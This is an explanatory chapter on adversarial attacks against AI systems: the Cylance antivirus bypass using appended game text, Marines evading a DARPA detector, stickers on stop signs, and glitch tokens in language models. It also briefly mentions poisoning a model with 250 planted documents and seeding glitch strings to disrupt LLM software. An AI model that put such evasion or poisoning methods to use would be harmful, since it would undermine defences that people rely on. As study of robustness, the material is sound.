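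Some people studied recordings of games against opponents they believed to be AlphaStar. Korzekwa lists several mistakes they found, such as trapping its own units behind its buildings, crowding its army into a dangerous bottleneck and sticking with a failing strategy. The recordings predate the final results, and the players could not be certain who their opponents were. But MaNa, quoted in DeepMind's October post, also said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

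## A malware detector that trusted text from a video game

In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, reported that CylancePROTECT, an antivirus program whose main defence was a neural network, accepted most known malicious programs once they contained text from a popular video game. They found this by taking the program apart, which anyone who buys a copy can do because it runs on the customer's own computer, whereas people who looked for AlphaStar's weaknesses had only recordings of its games to study. Ashkenazy and Zini's project took about a week, including the write-up, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

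### How the detector scored a file

Malware is software written to do harm, such as by stealing passwords or locking files for ransom. Older antivirus programs look for signatures, which are pieces of code or data that analysts have seen in earlier malware, so they can miss a program that no analyst has examined yet. Cylance, which BlackBerry bought for $1.4 billion, trained a network to recognise unfamiliar malware as well. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that the company trained the network on about a billion files and retrained it only about every six months.

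Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the product classified files. A parser read a file's properties, such as its structure, its date and any text inside it. The program turned these into 7,000 numerical features. The network converted the features into 256 numbers, then into another 256, and finally into a single score. Scores in the product's log ran from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless. The product blocked files that scored below a threshold.

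A second mechanism could overrule the network. It held profiles of a few dozen families of programs, each marked as acceptable or malicious, and measured how far a file was from each one:

distance = √[(x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)² + … + (xₙ − cₙ)²]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the file's features, after some rescaling, and c₁ to cₙ are the profile's. If the distance was small enough, the profile's verdict replaced the network's. Cylance called such a profile a centroid, and its patent *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval* (Luan, Wallace and Wolff, 2019) describes the idea.

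### Why text from a game looked safe

Malware detectors are prone to blocking harmless games because game makers often scramble their code to deter cheating and copying, and malware authors also scramble theirs to hide what it does. Ashkenazy told Vice that Cylance had been getting false alarms for games, and one profile on the list of exceptions was named after a well-known online game.

Retraining the network would have been the thorough solution. Beveridge, Buckingham and colleagues (2020) explain why Cylance wanted a faster one in *Artefact Classification Using Xenospace Centroids*, a patent application the company filed in December 2018. Retraining takes a lot of computing power and may also require the company to update and redistribute the software that extracts the features. Developers can add a profile alongside the network much more quickly. The application doesn't mention games,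 but it is consistent with Skylight Cyber's guess that the developers needed a quick way to stop some wrong verdicts.

The list of exceptions was hard to abuse directly because a malicious file would have had to resemble a listed program in thousands of features. But it led the researchers to suspect that Cylance had later retrained the main network to accept the listed programs, and that the network now gave too much weight to the text inside them. When they added text from the game to a file, the network's own score rose sharply. The effect remained when they kept only the phrases that the network took into account, about 1% of the text. This is good evidence that the weight on those phrases, rather than the larger file size, caused the change.

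It is less certain how the phrases got so much weight. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that a model learns the attributes of good files in training, and that the company might have overestimated how good some of them were.

Some invented numbers show how such a weight can reverse a verdict. Suppose a detector adds up the evidence in a file, counts signs of harm as negative, and blocks the file if the total is below 0. It reports the total as a score between −1 and +1, using the function tanh. A password stealer has three suspicious features:

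−0.9 − 0.7 − 0.4 = −2.0, and tanh(−2.0) ≈ −0.96

Training has also given each of 20 phrases from a game a value of +0.2. If the password stealer contains all 20, the result is

−2.0 + (20 × 0.2) = +2.0, and tanh(2.0) ≈ +0.96

The suspicious features are still present and count as much as before. Each phrase has little influence, but nothing limits their combined effect. If no malicious file in the training data contained text from the game, training never penalized this mistake.

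### How many altered files got through

Skylight Cyber first tested altered versions of well-known hacking tools. The score for Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows, rose from −852 to +999. The researchers then altered the ten most common kinds of malware on a list for May 2019, and the detector accepted all ten.

Their largest test used 384 malicious files from online collections. Vice reports that the average score rose from about −920 to +630 and that about 84% of the files got through. A stronger version of the method raised the share to 88.54%, or 340 files. The researchers also ran altered programs on virtual machines with the full product switched on, and it did not stop them.

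The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that publishes notices of serious software flaws, treated the result as a real vulnerability. Its notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives a success rate of about 85% and reports that Cylance measured 50% in internal tests. Skylight Cyber tested 384 files, so the margin of error on its figure is only about four percentage points, and chance can't explain the difference unless Cylance tested very few files. The two companies probably used different malware or different versions of the method.

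An attacker can try altered files on a private copy of the detector and use only one that gets through, so the difference between the two rates matters less than it seems. The notice also concludes that an attack would take little effort at either rate.

### The company's reply and its repair

Ashkenazy and Zini did not warn the company before publishing on 18 July, because they did not regard the weakness as an ordinary software vulnerability. In its first response, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed that the method could get past the product's anti-malware component. On 21 July, the company disputed the word "universal". It said the method defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances, and pointed out that the product also had other protections, such as controls on scripts and memory.

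Skylight Cyber used "universal" to mean that the same simple change worked on almost any malicious program, whereas attackers usually have to adapt each program separately. Its results support that claim, although the detector still caught about one in nine altered files. The detector's maker was right that other protections might stop some attacks, but they did not stop the programs that the researchers ran on virtual machines.

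To repair the detector, the company added parser checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features had a disproportionate influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In the invented example, the change to the model might limit the text's contribution to +1.5. The altered password stealer would then score −0.5 before tanh, and the detector would block it. But it would also block a real game whose suspicious features subtracted more than 1.5. Ashkenazy similarly told Vice that the bias towards games was there for a reason, so removing it without causing more false alarms could not be simple. Permeh expected retraining to be quick.

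The company then paid for an independent test. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the testing firm SE Labs altered common malware using Skylight Cyber's method and some others, and that the updated detector caught every file. This is good evidence that the repair worked against the known method, but weaker evidence that it would stop someone who takes the new version apart to find a new weakness. The repaired KataGo, for example, lost to new versions of the ring attack.

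The CERT Coordination Center expected the repair to block the specific phrases and make similar methods harder to find. But it thought attackers could almost certainly still manipulate the remaining features enough to fool the detector. It based this mainly on research showing that small changes to an image can reverse a classifier's verdict, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether program files were as easy to manipulate. The repair also reached customers unevenly. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that its method still worked on the home edition, but said it could not check the business edition.

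### False alarms and missed threats

If a detector blocks files that score below a threshold, making the threshold stricter catches more malware but also blocks more harmless programs. Harmless files are far more common than malicious ones, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a company's computers check 100,000 harmless files and 100 malicious ones in a day. A detector that catches 96% of malware and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless files will stop 96 malicious files and raise 1,000 false alarms.

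Those rates are realistic. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) report about the same rates for a system they built to resemble commercial products. If the company adjusted the threshold so that only 0.1% of harmless files set off an alarm, it would have 900 fewer false alarms a day. If the detector then caught only 90% of malware, six more malicious files would get through. Staff would notice the drop in false alarms at once, but they might not learn about the six files until one did damage. This gives developers a strong incentive to reduce false alarms first.

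An exception reduces false alarms for one program without changing the threshold for everything else. The safest kind uses a hash, a short code computed from the whole file. Any change to the file changes its hash, so an altered copy loses the exception. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues made exceptions for Windows system files this way, using 2,648 hashes. But a game's hash also changes with every update, so the developers have to keep the list current. A broader exception needs less work, but a malicious program may also qualify for it.

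Hand-written exceptions can fail in the same way. InfoGuard's *Decrypting and Abusing Predefined BIOCs in Palo Alto Cortex XDR* reports that one built-in exception switched off about half of that security product's rules for detecting suspicious behaviour. Palo Alto Networks removed the broadest exceptions in February 2026. VPNCentral's *Researchers decrypt Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC rules* says attackers may still find narrower ones.

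### How well newer detectors resist altered files

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same set of about 600,000 files from 2017 or earlier. They then altered 5,000 malicious programs without breaking them. One method was to add content from harmless software, which is similar to what Skylight Cyber did.

The table shows five of the detectors. The first two columns of scores combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The last column is an index of how well detection holds up as the changes grow larger, not the share of altered files caught. A perfect score is 1 in every column.

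| Detector | What it examines | Ordinary test files | Files from 2019 to 2022 | Altered malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmberGBDT | Features that experts chose | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | Up to 100 KB of the raw file | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | Up to 2 MB of the raw file | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | Up to 500 KB of the raw file | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | The file converted to an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

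The five detectors score almost equally on ordinary files, so a buyer who compared only those scores could easily choose one that fails against the weakest attacks. Every detector also did worse on newer files, so a vendor may not be able to train a model once and leave it for years. BBDnn's good result may be partly accidental, because much of the added content probably fell outside the 100 KB it examines.

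Some of the 30 detectors used methods with a mathematical guarantee against small changes to a file. These detectors classify many partial or altered copies of the file and take a majority vote. When the researchers applied these methods to BBDnn, its score on altered malware fell from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.62. The researchers suggest that content from harmless programs filled enough of the copies to change the result of the vote. The scores could be even lower under direct attack, but the voting detectors were too slow to attack directly, so they were tested only on files made to fool other detectors.

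Skylight Cyber and the CERT Coordination Center recommended combining a trained model with older methods. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues tested a combination that checks a file against signatures, then with a trained model, then with a second model that judges the program's behaviour in an emulator. In the most robust version, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Vendors often store signatures on customers' computers, so the lower figure may better predict how well signatures would work against a determined attacker.

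That version took at least four seconds per file on average, because every file that looked harmless still had to go through the emulator. The faster versions accepted a file immediately if the first model gave it a low enough probability of being malware. The version that was fastest to train used a limit of about 3.7% and caught 96% of ordinary malware, but an attacker who fooled the first model could avoid the emulator.

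*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that adversarial training brought only marginal gains against changes to program files and severely reduced detection of ordinary malware. The detector in that study already resisted those changes surprisingly well, so it had less to gain than a weaker detector would.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proposes limiting what a detector can learn so that extra content can raise a file's suspicion score but never lower it. Adding text from a game then cannot help an attacker. In the invented example, the 20 phrases would have no effect and the password stealer would stay at −0.96. But the detector would also have to ignore those phrases in the game itself, and would block the game for any suspicious feature at all.

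## Cameras deceived by disguises and altered signs

Eight US Marines found a weakness in a person-detecting robot by playing a game with it, whereas Skylight Cyber had to take Cylance's detector apart to find one. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes this in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. The robot came from Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

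### A robot that had learned what walking people look like

A DARPA team spent six days training the robot with the Marines. According to Business Insider, the Marines then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected. It detected none of the eight who tried. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way, and another walked behind branches taken from a fir tree.

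HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* describes the software as trained to detect humans walking. If so, the somersaults probably worked because the training data had no examples of them, and the engineers could have fixed that by filming some.

A person hidden by a box is a harder case, because the image shows only a box and a network that detects no person has arguably classified it correctly. A human guard would still raise the alarm, since boxes do not normally move across a road. The designers wanted a warning whenever anyone approached, but they had trained the system on the narrower task of recognising people, so more pictures of people would not have helped it detect the box as a threat.

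In this anecdote, people with no special equipment invented several working disguises almost at once, but they had just spent six days watching what the engineers taught the robot, which an enemy soldier would not have done. The anecdote covers only one day, so it can't show how often the robot would have missed people in ordinary use.

### How tiny changes can reverse a verdict

The Marines' disguises were obvious to any person watching, but an image classifier can also fail on a picture that looks unchanged to people. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misjudges it. In the best-known case, from 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

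Their explanation needs only addition. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or about 150,000 inputs. Let each value run from 0 to 1, and let the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change then pushes the score upwards, and the total is

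150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15

A change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, too little for most people to notice. But a change of 15 in the score is large. If the classifier converts a score s into a probability with the usual formula 1/(1 + e^−s), raising the score from −7 to +8 raises the probability from about 0.1% to 99.97%.

Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing, because about half the changes push the score up and half push it down. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01, the typical effect of random noise is

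√150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

The effect of noise is nearly 400 times smaller than that of the deliberate change. A developer who tests a classifier with noisy pictures could therefore find it very stable and learn nothing about how it behaves under attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that the parts of a deep network behave so nearly like a single weighted sum that the same arithmetic applies for small changes to the input. To find the right direction in which to change each image, they used the calculation that adjusts the weights during training, but applied it to the image. This takes one pass through the network.

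The arithmetic explains how small changes add up, but not why training gives weight to patterns that people cannot see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these patterns do help to predict what is in a photograph, and that training rewards a network for using anything that helps. They tested this by slightly altering training images until a network misclassified them, then relabelling each image with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the labels looked wrong, with pictures of dogs marked as cats. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs in ten categories. In one version of the experiment, it was right about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. It can only have learned this from the patterns that people do not see.

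The two accounts are broadly compatible. If the fragile patterns are useful on average, as the second account holds, repairing a classifier by making it ignore them will usually reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. The second account also suggests why one altered image often fools several networks. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to find the same patterns, so an attacker who cannot see inside the target can prepare the attack on a different model and hope that it works on the target too.

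### Stickers on stop signs

Fooling a camera by changing an object is harder than changing an image file, because a camera on a moving car sees a road sign from many distances and angles and in changing light, and any of these can ruin a faint pattern. Researchers therefore used bolder patterns and searched for one that worked on average over many simulated views. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues stuck a few black and white rectangles on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A network read it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames they tested. *Rogue Signs*, a paper from the same year, describes how to make advertisements and logos register as traffic signs, and reports success in over 95% of frames.

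In both cases, the researchers attacked a recognition system they had set up themselves. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed limit signs in real driving conditions. These studies did not establish how widely such attacks would work on cars that people buy.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They presented the work, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at a security conference in February 2025. The researchers chose the three published attacks that had hidden a sign from a detection model other than the one they were designed on. They prepared each attack on two public detection models, because the carmakers' software is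 secret, and printed the results as stickers for stop signs and 25 mph signs.

One car could read both kinds of sign and the other three could read only one, so there were 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time.

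| Attack | Success on its own target model, as repeated by Wang, Xie and colleagues | Success on other laboratory models, from the original paper | Combinations that fooled a commercial car |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 60.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 84.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, a rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% against other models in the original papers. Both involved the stop sign and the same car, and both worked in all three drives. The laboratory results did not predict which attacks would fool a real car. RP2 fooled one despite being the weakest of the three on unfamiliar models, while FTE, by far the strongest, fooled none.

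Poor copying is unlikely to explain the failures, because the copied attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were designed to attack. But each combination was tested in only three drives, and an attack that worked a third of the time would fail all three in about 30% of tests. Some of the attacks in the 28 failed combinations may therefore work occasionally, but after 84 failed drives it is unlikely that many do.

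### Why most attacks failed on real cars

Part of the explanation may be the ordinary code around the network. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still reacted to the missing sign in every trial. Their software stores a detected sign's type and position until the car has passed it, which the researchers call spatial memorisation. Many laboratory systems instead use object tracking, which typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

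With such a memory, a sticker that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. Suppose the car gets ten separate chances, and the sticker hides the sign 90% of the time. The chance that it works all ten times is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

If the sticker works only half the time, the chance falls to 0.1%. Earlier papers mostly reported the average over all frames, so a sticker that worked half the time looked like a serious threat. When Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated success rates for some earlier attacks to allow for memory, rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even where the attacker had full access to the model.

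Repetition helped the attacker in the earlier example of a website that blocks forbidden images, because one success was enough, but it helps a car detect a sign that stickers are meant to hide. The car's memory, however, makes it easier for an attacker to make the car see a sign that isn't there. A fake sign that fools the network in only one frame in ten will succeed at least once in ten chances about 65% of the time, and the software then stores the mistake. These calculations treat the chances as independent. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so the real differences will be smaller, though in the same direction. The road tests covered only stickers that hide signs, so their reassuring result is not evidence that cars resist fake ones.

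Memory cannot fully explain the cars' resistance, because the one car that did not store signs resisted all six stop-sign attacks, while the car fooled by two of them did store signs. The secrecy of the commercial networks probably helped too, since an attack prepared on a public model may rely on patterns that the carmaker's network does not use. Secrecy gives limited protection, though, because an attacker with access to one of these cars could test stickers on it in private. The tests may also overstate the cars' resistance, because a car driving at 5 mph has far longer to detect a sign than it would at normal road speeds.

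### Traffic cones on driverless taxis

In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise. Each car stopped, turned on its hazard lights and stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The group was protesting against plans to let the two companies expand their paid services in the city, which state regulators approved in August. Waymo called the protest vandalism.

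The cone on the bonnet was a real object, so the trick did not depend on the car misperceiving anything. Stopping is a sensible response when the software cannot tell whether it is safe to drive, and the protesters exploited this caution, which the designers had built in. Nakamura did something similar when he set up blocked positions against Rybka, exploiting a rule that was right in nearly every game.

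Better image recognition would not remove this exploit. Programmers could let a car drive on when it is confident that the object is only a cone, but the cone also blocks part of the car's view, and if the car is wrong it could drive off with a person on the bonnet. A needless stop does less harm, since it only loses the company a fare and annoys the drivers behind, so I expect any responsible designer to leave the car easy to stop.

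### Recognition by shape and by texture

Stickers and fir branches change an object's surface but mostly leave its outline alone, and it is well documented that networks can rely on surface texture more than people do. Robert Geirhos and colleagues noticed that a little image noise, which barely affects people, badly disrupted networks. Geirhos explains in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that noise leaves an object's shape mostly intact but quickly destroys fine texture. The group then made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly identified the objects by shape, while the networks of the time mostly used texture.

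Such a test shows which cue decides the network's answer when the two conflict. Even when shape doesn't decide the answer, the network may still have information about it in its middle layers, as *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out. Training data can also change the result a good deal. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* proposes a more direct test, using pairs of pictures that have the same local texture but whose parts are arranged to show different objects. A model gets credit only if it recognises both objects.

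Newer networks do use shape, but not nearly as well as people. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, from May 2026, five leading networks classified pictures with conflicting cues by shape in 35% of trials, by texture in 27%, and by neither in the rest. People identified the shape correctly in 87% of trials, though the comparison favours them somewhat because the researchers told them which cue to use. Even so, 87% is well above the 62% of trials in which the networks matched either cue.

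In a larger study, published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using 240 images from 48 everyday categories. *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the news agency dpa, describes the images. Some were solid black silhouettes, and some were patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. Others filled the picture with small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its overall shape. The networks did worse than the people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions.

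In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the networks failed completely, classifying cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail. Those answers make some sense, because a field of small crosses does look like chain mail, and a classifier that must choose one label can't output "a cat made of crosses". But they also show how completely a surface pattern can override an outline, which is useful to anyone designing a disguise.

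Networks trained on both images and text generally came closer to human results, but lost that advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue. The study points to a likely place to look for exploits, but it did not involve attackers and so did not measure how well those exploits would work.

### Machine and human accuracy in 2026

*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (January 2026) found that recent models matched or exceeded human accuracy in its experiments on less contrived pictures. The models needed far more practice than people do. Temple University (2025) reports a study in which children aged three to five outperformed the best vision models, except those with more visual experience than a human could ever have.

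Deliberate attacks still leave a wide gap. The standard defence is adversarial training, which for images replaces the ordinary training error with a worst-case one:

average over all training images of [the largest error that any permitted change to the image can cause]

The training program searches for the most damaging small change to each image, then adjusts the weights to resist it. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues used this method to train networks on small photographs in ten categories. An attacker could change each brightness value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Their best network classified about 74% of the attacked images correctly, while an undefended network gets almost none right. People scored about 90%, partly because some of the altered images no longer clearly showed the original object. The team projected that more data and computing power would bring networks towards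 the same 90%, but judged it impractical to get there by scale alone.

Those figures also apply only to the kind of change the training covered. A sticker alters a few pixels by a large amount, and a cardboard box alters nearly all of them, so neither falls within the limit of 8 steps. Similarly, KataGo learned to resist known rings but lost to new ones.

Researchers disagree about whether more data can correct the reliance on texture. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues that it cannot in purely feed-forward convolutional networks, because their design causes the problem, and calls for new designs that combine information from the whole image. Baker and Elder (2022) support part of this in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*. They rearranged the parts of animal silhouettes while keeping the local features. This made recognition harder for people,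 but the networks were insensitive to the change. The models that outperformed young children are some evidence that more data can help, since enough visual experience made up the difference on that test. But the image-and-text networks in the *iScience* study had also been trained on enormous numbers of pictures, and they still did worse than people when only the silhouette was left.

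## Language models: unlearned tokens and planted documents

Language models train on far more data than image classifiers, often trillions of words, so their developers can read only a tiny part of it. The text may lack some strings that will later appear in a model's input, and outsiders may have planted others. In early 2023 OpenAI's ChatGPT could not repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", which was in its vocabulary but had probably almost never appeared in its training data. In 2025 researchers found that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

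### How a model reads text

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with its number on a fixed list. The model has a row of adjustable numbers, called an embedding, for each token on the list. Training adjusts each embedding until it holds the information the model needs about that token.

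Developers usually build the list by byte-pair encoding. The method starts from single characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a collection of text, joins it into a new token, and repeats this until the list is long enough. Suppose a tiny collection contains "the" 10 times, "then" 4 times and "hen" 3 times. The pair "h" and "e" occurs 17 times, so "he" becomes the first new token. A "t" comes before "he" 14 times, so "the" is next, followed by "then" and "hen". At that point "he" is still on the list, but longer tokens have replaced it everywhere in the collection.

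Leftovers of this kind are one source of tokens that a model never learns. Tokens can also go unlearned when developers build the token list from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection and absent from the second gets a token but no training examples. Its embedding then stays close to its random starting values or, under a common training setting, shrinks towards zero. A person can copy an unfamiliar word letter by letter, but the model receives only a token number, whose embedding contains almost no information about the letters.

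### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding such tokens by accident. They grouped the tokens of OpenAI's GPT models by the similarity of their embeddings and looked up the token nearest the centre of each group. The same few odd strings kept appearing, among them "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan". Many of these were close to the centre of all 50,257 token embeddings.

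The two researchers found little through a web search, so they asked ChatGPT. It treated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute" and repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older OpenAI model gave even stranger replies when they asked it to repeat such strings. Some replies were evasions, such as "I can't hear you", and others spelled out unrelated words. One string produced "You're a jerk" and another "You are a banana". The replies sometimes changed between attempts even with the model's randomness switched off.

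Rumbelow and Watkins then asked the older model to repeat every token on the list, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that the older model seemed to get wrong. That left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were merely confusing, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The other 133 or so made the models stall, invent something or give abusive replies.

Many of the strings appeared to come from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had used such pages to build the token list but had left them out of the more carefully chosen training text. Several strings are usernames or parts of them. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) notes that this string may refer to a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. "SolidGoldMagikarp" appears to be another username from the same forum.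 A username with that many posts appears often enough to be given its own token, even though the posts contain little except numbers.

By 14 February 2023 OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT, but its other models still gave strange replies. Willison reports that in June GPT-4 read "davidjl" with a space before it as "jndl" or "JDL".

### An automatic search

Testing tokens by conversation is slow and depends on noticing odd replies. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used the model's embeddings to decide which tokens to test. In most models, they looked for unusually small embeddings, which suggest that a token rarely or never appeared in training.

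Some models use the same embeddings to read tokens and to predict them, and these needed another measure. At every training step, the model learns to give a lower probability to tokens that did not come next. A token that never comes next only ever moves away from the model's predictions, so all such tokens end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of some tokens they knew to be unused, and compared every other token with that average:

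distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| × |u|)

Here e is the token's embedding, u is the average, and |e| and |u| are their lengths. The product e · u multiplies the two rows number by number and adds up the results. A distance near 0 means the token's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the unused ones.

Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of each list, using prompts that made repeating the token the obvious continuation. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. The developers of one model, OLMo, had published its training data, so Land and Bartolo could compare the measures with how often each token had appeared, and the measures closely followed the real counts. When they tested OLMo's whole list, they confirmed 191 under-trained tokens, over 90% of which were in the most suspicious 2%.

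The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Tokens on the list | Confirmed as under-trained | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 32 | 0.10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 462 | 0.36% |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,047 | 1.35% |
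| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |

These counts support the idea that many tokens are under-trained because the text used to build the token list differs from the text used to train the model. GPT-J uses GPT-2's list but was trained on other text, and it has three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is one of them, although it did not meet the threshold in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX's developers built its list from its training data, and only 10 tokens were under-trained. OLMo uses the same list with different training data and has 178. The mismatch cannot explain everything, because the two Gemma models share a list and the smaller one has four times as many under-trained tokens.

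A single document can put a token on the list. Land and Bartolo traced several tokens of StarCoder2, a programming model, to one file of word game solutions that included words for Swiss German dialects.

They could not inspect the embeddings of commercial models, so they tried likely strings and watched for failures. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of them, and Claude 2.1, from the AI company Anthropic, failed on some. None of the strings worked on Claude 3. But they came from Claude 2's token list, and Claude 3 seems to use a different one, so this is weak evidence that Claude 3 had no such tokens.

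Outsiders can use these failures to learn which model another was built from. Land and Bartolo found that a model sold by the French company Mistral could not repeat strings that typically cause Llama 2 to fail. This was consistent with earlier signs that Mistral had built its model from Llama 2. Someone could also put such strings into a web page or database to disrupt software that passes the text to a language model.

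### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

The problem persisted into 2025. When a user asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word. Detection has since improved. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, 2026) searches for tokens that leave a model most uncertain about what should follow, and reports better results than earlier methods on ten models.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, also examined ten models, and asked each to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token on its list. Between 12% and 20% of the tokens failed at least one test. These figures are far higher than Land and Bartolo's, but the tests are much broader. A model can use a word fragment well and still miscount its letters, so the difference doesn't mean newer models are worse.

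Some of the failures would be easy for users to miss. When the researchers asked a model about "fortawesome", an icon library, it described a game about building forts. It answered correctly when they put a space in the middle of the name.

Tang and colleagues tried stopping the tokenizer from forming bad tokens in two models, so that it would cut the string into smaller, familiar pieces. This caused more failures than it fixed. It repaired 37% and 41% of the bad tokens but broke 10% and 6% of the good ones. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" out of "rastructure", so blocking "rastructure" also stops it from forming "Infrastructure".

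They then left the tokenizer alone and searched for the combination of good tokens that best replaced each bad one. Their program swaps in the replacement just before the text enters the model. The average failure rate fell from 14.88% to 2.27%, and text without bad tokens went through unchanged. In more practical tasks, such as copying a name or completing a line of code, accuracy on text with bad tokens rose from 45% to 68%.

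*GlitchCleaner*, a rival method, adds small trained parts to the network. Fan, Li and Li (2026) report that it repairs 86.88% of bad tokens on average. In the GlitchPatch comparison, it repaired 70.73%, while GlitchPatch repaired 85.10%. Each team's method did best in its own tests, so it is hard to say which would work better elsewhere.

Both repairs have an advantage over the repairs to KataGo, because a developer can test all 248,320 tokens of a Qwen model and find out which ones fail, whereas nobody can list every ring that might appear on a Go board. With GlitchPatch, the developer has to repeat the search whenever the model changes, but the search took at most about two hours on eight graphics chips. Testing single tokens still does not cover every combination of them.

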